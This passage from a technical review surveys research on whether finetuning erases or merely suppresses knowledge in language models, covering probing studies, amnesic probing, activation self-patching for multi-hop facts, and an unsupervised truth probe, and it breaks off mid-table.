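Training only the output layer beat full finetuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets designed to match the original training set as closely as possible.

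Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. A pretrained layer *B* turns an input *x* into features, and a new output layer *v* turns the features into a prediction. Since *v* starts from random weights or from zero, the first predictions are wrong even if the features are perfect. Full finetuning reduces the error by changing *v* and *B* together, and each step changes *B* in proportion to

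Σᵢ *eᵢ* *v* *xᵢ*ᵀ

where *eᵢ* is the error on training input *xᵢ*. If an input *u* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then every *xᵢ*ᵀ*u* is zero and the features of *u* stay as they were. The output layer, however, has adapted to the changed features of the training inputs.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Each input is a pair of numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the right output is their sum. The pretrained layer computes *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, which is already the right answer, and the output layer multiplies that sum by *v*. The second number is 0 in every training input.

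If only *v* changes, training sets it to 1, and the network is right on all inputs. If all the weights change and *v* starts at 0, *v* and *b*₁ rise together until their product is 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps *b*₁² − *v*² constant, here at 1, so training ends with *v* ≈ 0.79 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.27. The network is right on every training input, but *b*₂ is still 1, so it outputs 0.79 for the input (0, 1) instead of 1. If *v* had started at 2, the output would be 1.82.

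Training the output layer first avoids this, because once *v* is 1, no error is left to change *b*₁. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, but could not prove it for imperfect ones.

Their measurements on real networks point in the same direction as the theory. Full finetuning still did worse than training the output layer alone (61.3% against 67.1%) when they used the shifted test images to choose when to stop training. On a set of animal photographs, full finetuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training ones and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Training the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001. Under full finetuning, the features of shifted images moved almost 90% as far as the others, whereas some features in the linear proof do not move at all, so the proof describes an extreme case of what happens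 in a real network. The effect also depends on good pretrained features, and with a weaker pretrained model full finetuning could do better on shifted images too.

All ten shifts involve images. For language models, the theory applies most directly when finetuning adds a new output layer, as in BERT classifiers and in Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking task. It could help explain why their models did so much worse on relations that were missing from the finetuning data. Training the ranking layer first would be a simple way to test this. Chatbot developers usually keep the pretrained output layer, which removes this source of distortion.

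### Probing before and after finetuning

If finetuning erases grammatical information, a probe should do much worse on the finetuned model. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) finetuned BERT on inference (MNLI), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. They then froze each model and trained probes for eight properties of words and phrases. The largest drop from the pretrained model was 2.9 F1 points, for semantic roles after finetuning on SQuAD. By comparison, BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained model on the same probes.

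After BERT was finetuned on MNLI, a probe's score for semantic roles fell by only 0.4 points, from 92.9, so the probe could still read who did what to whom. Yet classifiers finetuned on MNLI confuse "the judge followed the lawyer" with "the lawyer followed the judge" on HANS. Merchant and colleagues conclude that the information remains available but may not enter the prediction. The probing result and the HANS errors come from separately finetuned copies of BERT, but together they are good evidence that erased information is not the main cause of the errors.

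Finetuning mostly changed the top layers. Merchant and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states of pairs of tokens were before and after finetuning. For MNLI, the correlation between the two sets of similarities was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. Finetuning on SQuAD mainly changed the layers above the seventh, while finetuning on parsing changed the model from the fourth or fifth layer up. Hidden states changed much less for ordinary Wikipedia sentences than for MNLI pairs, which fits Kumar and colleagues' account that finetuning changes features mostly for the training examples.

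Other probes show larger losses. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) finetuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer. One of their probes detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. They applied it to the hidden state at the opening marker, from which the classifier computes its label, and to the average of all hidden states in the sentence. The table gives the change in the probe's accuracy in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

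| Model | Sentiment task: marker | Sentiment task: average | Grammar task: marker | Grammar task: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −4.6 | −3.2 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| RoBERTa | −7.2 | −4.9 | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| ALBERT | −5.2 | −2.7 | +3.4 | +0.7 |

In the grammar task, the models judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, which depends partly on word order. Training on this task made word order easier to read at the marker, but most of the gain disappears in the average over all tokens. Other tokens apparently already carried this information, and finetuning moved it to the marker. The losses after the sentiment task shrink less in the average, with more than half of each remaining. Mendelson and Belinkov used the same kind of test and found a loss at the marker after MNLI. There, likewise, the other tokens may have kept some of the information, but probably not all of it.

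Mosbach and colleagues warn against reading such changes as knowledge gained or lost, because accuracy depends heavily on where the probe reads. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) show one reason accuracy can fall. They probed BERT for the function of prepositions, such as whether one expresses a place or a time, before and after finetuning on other tasks. Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same tag, so it rewards the model for treating them alike. Finetuning on it lowered the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to 83.2%, while finetuning on a closely related preposition task raised it to 88.5%.

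Zhou and Srikumar also measured the distances between the regions that hidden states with different labels occupy. After finetuning on part-of-speech tagging, each of the 40 preposition functions lay closer to its nearest neighbour. Flat boundaries could still separate all 40, but the functions had become easier to confuse on new sentences.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

These studies compare models before and after finetuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the change step by step in a model whose knowledge they could specify completely. They used an artificial grammar with 24 symbols at each level. Each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of symbols one level down, and these six pairs work like synonyms. Four rounds of expansion turn one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. No pair belongs to two symbols,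 so every valid sequence has only one possible structure.

Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences from the smaller grammar. The new data contain nothing that the model has not learned, and nothing in them directly penalises its representations of the deleted rules. During this training they ran four tests:

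- **Generation:** the model writes sequences, and they count the share of expansions that use deleted rules.
- **Similarity:** they replace one expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compare the hidden states at a later token. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two as equivalent.
- **Activation probe:** a linear probe learns to name a symbol from its kept expansions, and they test it on the deleted ones.
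- **Prediction:** the model predicts a final token that follows the kept rules, after a context that uses deleted ones.

The share of deleted rules in the model's own output soon fell from about one half to near zero. It fell first at the lowest level of the grammar, and the time this took at level ℓ grew roughly as *k*^(ℓ/2), where *k* is the number of kept expansions. With *k* = 3, the top level took about 3^1.5 ≈ 5 times as long as the bottom. The similarity score stayed near 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could still use deleted rules that appeared in the context to predict what came next.

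Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. The finetuning data push steadily against generating deleted rules. The representations decline because random variation between batches slowly carries the weights away from their pretrained values. With learning rate η, the distance after *t* steps is roughly

- steady push: η*t*
- random variation: η√*t*

Covering a distance *d* therefore takes about *d*/η steps in the first case and (*d*/η)² in the second. Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast. Their experiments at three learning rates matched these predictions.

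In a further experiment, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression then levelled off, but the representations declined along the same curve, so continued suppression was not causing their slow decline. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could keep the representations intact for the whole run, while the model still avoided the deleted rules in its output.

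Two of their results complicate common tests for forgetting. Researchers often retrain a model on what it seems to have lost and treat slow relearning as a sign of erasure. Here relearning slowed even though the activation probe was still almost perfect. Finetuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely, and retraining had to undo this first. Prompting the model with a first half full of deleted rules did not bring them back, since the model processed the context correctly but continued with the kept rules. A prompt probe can therefore fail on a finetuned model that still has the information.

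In natural language, the gap between the loss of output and the deterioration of hidden states was narrower. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on English and French, then on English alone. It mostly stopped writing French well before step 100, while its hidden states for French began to deteriorate after about step 100, or 3.3 million tokens. When they reintroduced French before that point, the model recovered it almost immediately. After 1,000 steps, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. An ordinary finetuning run could easily be long enough for the hidden states to deteriorate.

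They also finetuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only certain formatting conventions in code, and saw the separation only "in limited cases". None of their experiments removes an individual fact. A grammar rule or a language comes up in a huge number of training examples, so facts that appear in only a few may be less durable.

### Finetuning on unfamiliar facts

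The facts in the finetuning data also affect whether a model keeps using the facts it already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably a pretrained model could already answer them, then finetuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown answers. The model learned the unknown answers more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could have answered from pretraining. Stopping training early avoided most of the added errors, because by then the model had fitted few of the unknown answers.

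A plausible reason is that training on an unknown answer teaches the model to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support. Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simplified transformer. They showed that training on poorly stored facts can teach the model to attend less to the name in the question and to give a common answer for that kind of question. If this happened with Obama, the model would name a popular university even though its weights still linked Obama to Harvard. Their experiments with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B agreed with the theory, since finetuning on less well-known facts, all of them true, led to lower accuracy on test questions than finetuning on well-known ones.

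The two papers differ on the best finetuning data. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on well-known facts alone worked as well as training on the whole dataset, or better. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall results by training on facts that the model knew less reliably, and training only on the best-known facts made it worse at using the others. The two groups used different models and sorted the facts differently, so the results may not conflict. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* treats the damage as forgetting, but lower accuracy on old facts fits Ghosal and colleagues' account equally well.

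### Rare facts in instruction-tuned models

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared activation probes with the answers of instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models. Because OLMo 2's training text is public, they could count how often each person, place or other entity occurs in it. On four-option questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 86.5% accuracy for common entities and 53.6% for entities that occur exactly once.

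Ye and colleagues contrast this 54% with a linear probe's score of 84%, which is the average probability the probe gave to correct answers, not its accuracy. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same score. They also trained a classifier on hidden states to score all four options and pick the highest, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives accuracy (%), with chance at 25%.

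| Model | Rare entities: model's answers | Rare entities: activation probe | Events after training: model's answers | Events after training: activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6 | 75.7 | 32.9 | 52.9 |
| 13B | 60.9 | 77.5 | 36.4 | 48.6 |
| 32B | 68.2 | 79.4 | 43.8 | 59.5 |

On rare entities, the probe's lead shrinks from 22 points to 11 as the models grow. But the probe leads by 12 to 20 points on events after training, whose answers the models cannot have stored, so it may be using cues in the wording of the options. On a second set of recent questions, the probe had almost no lead at 7B and did worse than the larger models' own answers, so such cues are not always present. Ye and colleagues also kept only recent questions that all three models had failed when asked in open-ended form, which may lower the models' scores in the last columns.

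Part of the probe's lead on rare entities comes from how Ye and colleagues collected the answers. They averaged the models' accuracy over 11 answers per question, ten of them sampled at random, while the probe always picks its top option. Adding five example questions to the prompt raised the 7B model's accuracy on rare entities to 63.3%, which removed almost half of the gap. They did not repeat the comparison on the models before instruction tuning, so the remaining gap may predate it.

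### Telling erasure from suppression

The clearest case of erasure is French in Luo and colleagues' bilingual model after 1,000 steps. By then the hidden states had deteriorated, an informative French context hardly helped the model predict the next English sentence, and its earlier training gave it almost no head start in relearning French. The clearest cases of suppression are the same model in its first hundred steps and the artificial grammar during most of its finetuning. BERT finetuned on MNLI is a milder case, since its semantic roles stayed readable while its answers followed word overlap. In Kumar and colleagues' account, the feature also survives, but the output layer no longer fits it.

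Separating these possibilities for a fact requires an activation probe on the same model before and after finetuning. The probe could be trained to name universities from the hidden states for other people, as Luo and colleagues' probe was trained on kept rules, and then tested on Obama. It should read several layers and tokens, because finetuning moves information around, and the researcher should retrain it on the finetuned model in case the direction encoding universities has changed. If the probe still finds Harvard, finetuning has not erased the fact. Training a new output layer on the finetuned model, with everything else frozen, would then show whether the fact is usable for the task and only the old output layer had failed to use it.

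A probe that fails after finetuning is weaker evidence, since the fact may survive in a form that the probe cannot read. If the finetuned model relearns the fact faster than a model that never learned it, that suggests some trace of the fact remains. Nobody appears to have run these tests on the roughly 3,600 facts that BERT recalled but did not use in Kazemnejad and colleagues' task, so finetuning could have either erased or suppressed them.

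## Interventions that test whether stored knowledge is used

If an activation probe can still recover "Harvard" from a finetuned model's hidden states, the fact is present, but the model's answer may not depend on it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first encodes the university, but all later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number would identify the university perfectly, but setting that number to zero would not change the model's answers.

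Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its hidden states and observing the output. They can remove the information and see whether the answers get worse. If the model fails to use a fact, they can copy the relevant hidden state to another layer and see whether the model then answers correctly.

### Properties that models encode without needing them

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. They kept only the pairs from the inference dataset MNLI in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these 69,652 training pairs, so it cannot help a model tell entailment from contradiction. They built two more sets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

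They trained four sentence encoders on each set. These encoders are older and simpler networks than BERT, and each turns a sentence into a single vector. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on random MNLI samples of the same size. The table shows how well a probe then read each property from one of the encoders, where chance is 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs (%) | Trained on pairs where the property never varies (%) |
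|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In all four encoders, making a property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started from random values, the probes scored only 61 to 71%, but whether the property varied in training still made little difference.

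The filtered sets were probably not perfectly uniform, because the automatic labels for tense and number matched those of the probing benchmark only 88 to 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic task, in which networks judged whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although these did the task about equally well. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason networks encode information that the task does not require.

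### Removing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well it could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from every hidden state the part that this classifier relies on.
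3. Train a new classifier on what is left and subtract again, until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned hidden states to BERT's output layer and check its predictions.

If the classifier relies on a single direction *w*, the subtraction is

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

For *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 1), this gives *h*′ = (−0.5, 0.5). Every cleaned state has *w*·*h*′ = 0, so the classifier can no longer tell these states apart.

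The table shows results for BERT's last layer, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any directions were removed. The last column gives its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
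|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information from BERT's representations did not hurt its predictions. Grammatical relations were the hardest of the six properties to probe, and removing them did the most damage. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the phrase-start result shows that a probe can detect a property accurately even when the output layer does not need it.

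That result holds for one layer and one way of using BERT. When BERT could not see the word, as in most of its pretraining, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. Removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect. A property may therefore matter in earlier layers and remain readable in later ones after the network has used it.

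With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech also hurt predictions of some words more than others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final".

### Damage to other information

Removing a property may also destroy other information, since taking out 738 of 768 directions leaves little for any prediction. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this with the random removal in the table and with a second test, in which they gave BERT the correct labels of the removed property as extra input and retrained the output layer. If only that property is missing, accuracy should recover. It recovered fully for four of the six properties and almost fully for the 45 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that removal had also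 destroyed other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared nullspace projection with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average hidden state of all other classes to the average hidden state of that class. LEACE removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict the property, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy (%), first after removing the property and second after removing the same number of random directions instead.

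| Property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the gentler methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three. These methods support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations and parts of speech, but they reduce the estimated effect of removing grammatical relations from 87 points to between 7 and 15. Probe accuracy is still a poor guide to the size of the effect, since the 12 parts of speech are the easiest of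 the three properties to probe but removing them does the least damage.

Removal can also be incomplete. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes to check interventions on BERT. BERT had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", which depends on whether "boy" is singular. Each intervention was scored from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully it changed the subject's grammatical number in BERT's representations) and selectivity (how little it changed the number of the other noun, "keys"). In the last layer, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same classifiers to turn singular into plural, instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72. At most settings, this method also reduced BERT's accuracy on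 the verbs from 98.6% to nearly zero, which is strong evidence that BERT relies on this information.

Removal may have scored low on completeness partly because of how it was checked. English has no sentences whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so the probes used for checking were never trained on hidden states that encode neither. For a fact about Obama, the corresponding test would replace Harvard with Stanford in the hidden state and check whether the finetuned model changes its answer.

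### New facts that models recall but cannot combine

These experiments suit information that a model is using. The most detailed study of facts that a model fails to use is *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* by Dai, Rao and colleagues. They finetuned models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before finetuning, the models answered only 4 to 6% of questions about these facts correctly. They use the term "Knowing–Using Gap" for the difference between how well a model recalls such facts and how well it answers questions that depend on them.

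The training data consist of questions about single facts. For example, a model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. Two kinds of test question combine such facts:

- **Chaining:** Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in the embryo? The model has to get from the embryo to IGFBP3 and from there to mecasermin.
- **Intersection:** Which gene or protein is a carrier for both acitretin and propiolactone? The model has learned the carrier of each drug separately, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin.

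Intersection questions are easier because the right answer is also the answer to both training questions. After finetuning on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-3B recalled 99.7% of them and answered 79.8% of the intersection questions correctly, but only 11.4% of the chaining questions.

Models also learned to use facts later than they learned to recall them. In separate runs, Dai and colleagues trained models on only the facts needed for one chaining question. Qwen-2.5-3B memorized the facts after an average of 11 passes over the data. In about a third of the runs, it also learned to answer the question, after an average of 17 passes.

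### Copying hidden states between layers

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching. For a chaining question that starts from "embryo", it works as follows:

1. Run the finetuned model on the question and save the hidden state of "embryo" after one layer, the source.
2. Run the same question again, and at another layer, the target, overwrite the hidden state of "embryo" with the saved one.
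3. Let the remaining layers continue from there and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of source and target layers. In 36 of these, the source and target are the same layer, so the copy changes nothing. The procedure adds no outside information, because the model computed the copied state from the same question.

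Dai and colleagues repeated the scan throughout finetuning. Before a model had memorized the facts, copying rarely helped. Of the runs that eventually succeeded, 73% with Llama-3.1-8B and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B had at least one pair of layers for which copying restored the right answer at the moment of memorization. Without copying, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of the runs. The set of helpful pairs then grew until the model needed no copying. In failed runs the set also grew, but it stopped growing before the model could answer without copying. Their explanation is that finetuning rewards only recall, so once recall is nearly perfect, the loss is too small to change the network much further.

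The table gives accuracy (%) on biomedical chaining questions after finetuning on 1,000 facts. The Thinking column shows accuracy when the model was prompted for two reasoning steps before the answer. In the next column, the copied state came from an unrelated question. A dash marks a test that Dai and colleagues did not report.

| Model | Facts recalled | Chaining | Thinking | Unrelated state | Self-patching |
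|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | – | 20.7 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | – | – | 45.8 |

Self-patching raised Qwen-2.5-3B's chaining score on academic facts from 5.2% to 28.8% and its score on biomedical intersection questions from 79.8% to 98.6%. Thinking lowered the biomedical score to 38.7%, possibly in part because the scoring rejected any output without the label "Answer:".

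The self-patching scores are upper bounds, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and picking that pair requires knowing the answer. The scores therefore don't show that self-patching works better than thinking, which gets one attempt and doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. The control with unrelated states is also weaker than it looks, because it copies only between matching layers. For Qwen-2.5-3B, it had 36 chances per question, compared with 1,296 for self-patching. It still gained 7 points, which shows that disturbing the network can produce right answers by itself.

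Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In runs where Qwen-2.5-7B had memorized the facts but failed to chain them, copying the state of the starting entity rescued 64% of the questions, compared with 14% for the state at a random token. The layer pairs that worked best were also similar across questions, with targets in the middle layers. Much the same pairs helped when the copied state came from the training question about the first fact (correlation 0.80).

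### The routing hypothesis and a loss built on it

Dai and colleagues conclude that finetuning puts new facts in early or late layers, where they are easy to recall, while the middle layers combine facts. On this account, the model stores the new fact, but the fact does not reach the layers that would combine it with others. This is the fifth of the six explanations.

Self-patching is consistent with this idea but does not prove it. Copying a late state into an earlier layer also lets the middle layers process it a second time, and that extra computation could help even if the fact had been in the right place. Copying an early state into a middle layer skips computation instead, and this often helped too. The skipped layers may have been turning the state into an answer to the training question, which the model then could not build on.

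A better test is to change the training and see whether the model improves without any copying. Dai and colleagues added a second term to the finetuning loss that pulls the entity's hidden state at a middle layer towards its state at a late layer:

loss = −log *p*(answer) + λ · average of ‖*h*_middle − *h*_late‖² / ‖*h*_late‖²

The average is over the tokens of the entity's name. The late layer's state is treated as fixed, so training changes the middle layer's state to match it. The middle layer is halfway through the network, and the late layer is three quarters of the way through. This method, called layer-wise representation self-distillation, uses only the single-fact training questions. The table gives chaining accuracy (%) with λ = 1, averaged over three runs.

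| Model | Ordinary finetuning | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

All 12 runs beat ordinary finetuning from the same random seed, and the models still recalled about 98% of the facts. Applying the term to the tokens just before the name brought no gain, so the effect depends on the entity's own hidden state. These results are better evidence for routing than the patching scores. Dai and colleagues chose the two layers by their chaining score in a pilot on Qwen-2.5-3B, but then kept the same relative depths for every question and model instead of picking the best pair for each question.

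But more than four in five answers to chaining questions were still wrong, and a pilot run on Qwen-2.5-3B suggests that making the layers more alike may matter more than bringing a late state to an earlier layer. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, while pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%.

### Facts that the network resolves too late

Models also fail to combine facts that they learned in pretraining. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. The paper compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

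To see when the bridge entity appears, the researchers copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into a different prompt that makes the model describe what the state encodes. The description named the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers, even when the model had got the combined question wrong. The final answer appeared later, at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, bridge entities such as John Lennon first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

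Biran and colleagues argue that by the time the bridge entity is available, the remaining layers may not store the second fact. They tested this by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, giving the model another chance to retrieve the fact. Copying between at least one pair of layers corrected the answer in 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. As with self-patching, this is an upper bound because it uses the best pair for each question.

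Biran and colleagues propose late resolution, in which the first fact arrives too late for the layers that hold the second. Dai and colleagues instead propose a routing problem, in which finetuning stores the new facts away from the layers that combine them. Copying a late state to an earlier layer could help in both cases, so the patching scores cannot distinguish the two explanations.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch and found a problem similar to the one Biran and colleagues describe. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus some questions that combined two facts. The models learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared as the second step of other training questions, but never if it had appeared only on its own.

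These models had correctly computed the bridge entity by layer 5 of 8. But when the input was a single fact, they had also computed its answer by layer 5, so the upper layers had only learned to turn that answer into output. Training had never required those layers to look up a fact about an entity passed up from the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and ran the input through twice. With the same facts available at both stages, the models generalized to all the types of combination.

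*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports the same dependence on position. Models could use a fact from single-fact questions as the first or second step of two-hop reasoning only if the fact had appeared in that position during training.

An analysis of GPT-2 Large in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) is also consistent with different layers handling different steps. On 100 two-step questions, layers 0 to 10 contributed mainly to retrieving the first fact, and a cluster around layers 17 to 22 may combine the facts.

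Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models always work through the steps in order. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer could be decoded from layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that models recall many related facts at once and that later layers pick out the relevant one. In this account, failures occur when recall or selection is too weak. They found no such inversion on two-step questions, so their results challenge Biran and colleagues' account only for longer chains.

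### The wrong layer or the wrong form

Shi (2026) challenges Dai and colleagues most directly, arguing in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that finetuning stores new facts in the wrong form. Shi's experiments change facts that a model already holds. After a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it can state this, but it may still name the leader of the person's former country when asked for the head of state of that person's country.

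Shi compared the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the unedited model's hidden state when it reads "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between the two at layer 24 rose from 0.70 before finetuning to 0.79 after, where 0 means identical. Finetuning had taught the model to say "Japan" without bringing the phrase's hidden state closer to the one for Japan.

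Replacing that hidden state with the state for "Japan" raised accuracy on two-step completions from 21–28% to about 55%, whichever existing finetuning method had taught the fact. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The result shows that the second step still works when it receives the right input. It does not show that the finetuned model had the fact in usable form anywhere, because the intervention supplies the answer to the first step.

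Shi then added a loss term that pulls the phrase towards the state for "Japan" during finetuning. On 213 two-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% with this term and 30% without it. Dai and colleagues' method scored 23% on the same questions. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 11% against 30%. Shi thinks the method fails because it copies the model's own late states, which encode a word to output instead of an entity to reason about.

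Shi overwrote existing facts in a separate finetuning run for each case, while Dai and colleagues taught their models 1,000 new facts at once. Their method may help with new facts and still fail to replace old ones. But Shi's result shows that bringing a state to the middle layers is not enough if it has the wrong form, so the third and fifth explanations overlap.

Shi also tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step questions about its original facts, before any editing, and it got 54% right. It therefore failed on 46%, compared with 70% after ordinary finetuning, so about two thirds of the failures after finetuning could reflect the difficulty of combining any two facts without writing out the first. Dai and colleagues report no such baseline, so part of the gap between 99.7% recalled and 11.4% used may have nothing to do with how finetuning stores facts. Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking task needs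 only one fact per question, so a self-patching scan on its errors, with the pair of layers fixed in advance, would test routing without the added difficulty of combining facts.

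## Reading hidden states against reading answers

Some researchers compare an activation probe with the same model's answers, with no finetuning in between. If the probe is right more often, finetuning cannot be the only cause of the gap. However, most of these probes are trained on labelled examples of the task, while the model is only given a prompt, so the probe may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

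### A truth direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels altogether. Their method works on yes-no questions:

1. Write each question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and save the hidden state at the last token of each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the two groups no longer differ just because of the added word.
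3. Train a linear probe that turns each state into a probability that the version is true.
4. Answer "Yes" if the average of *p*_yes and 1 − *p*_no is above 0.5.

The probe's training minimizes

loss = [*p*_yes − (1 − *p*_no)]² + min(*p*_yes, *p*_no)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not depend on the right answer, so the method finds a direction without learning which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning the ends and kept the better one.

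The experiments covered six models and ten datasets with equal numbers of both answers. The table gives averages over five of the models, because the sixth had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
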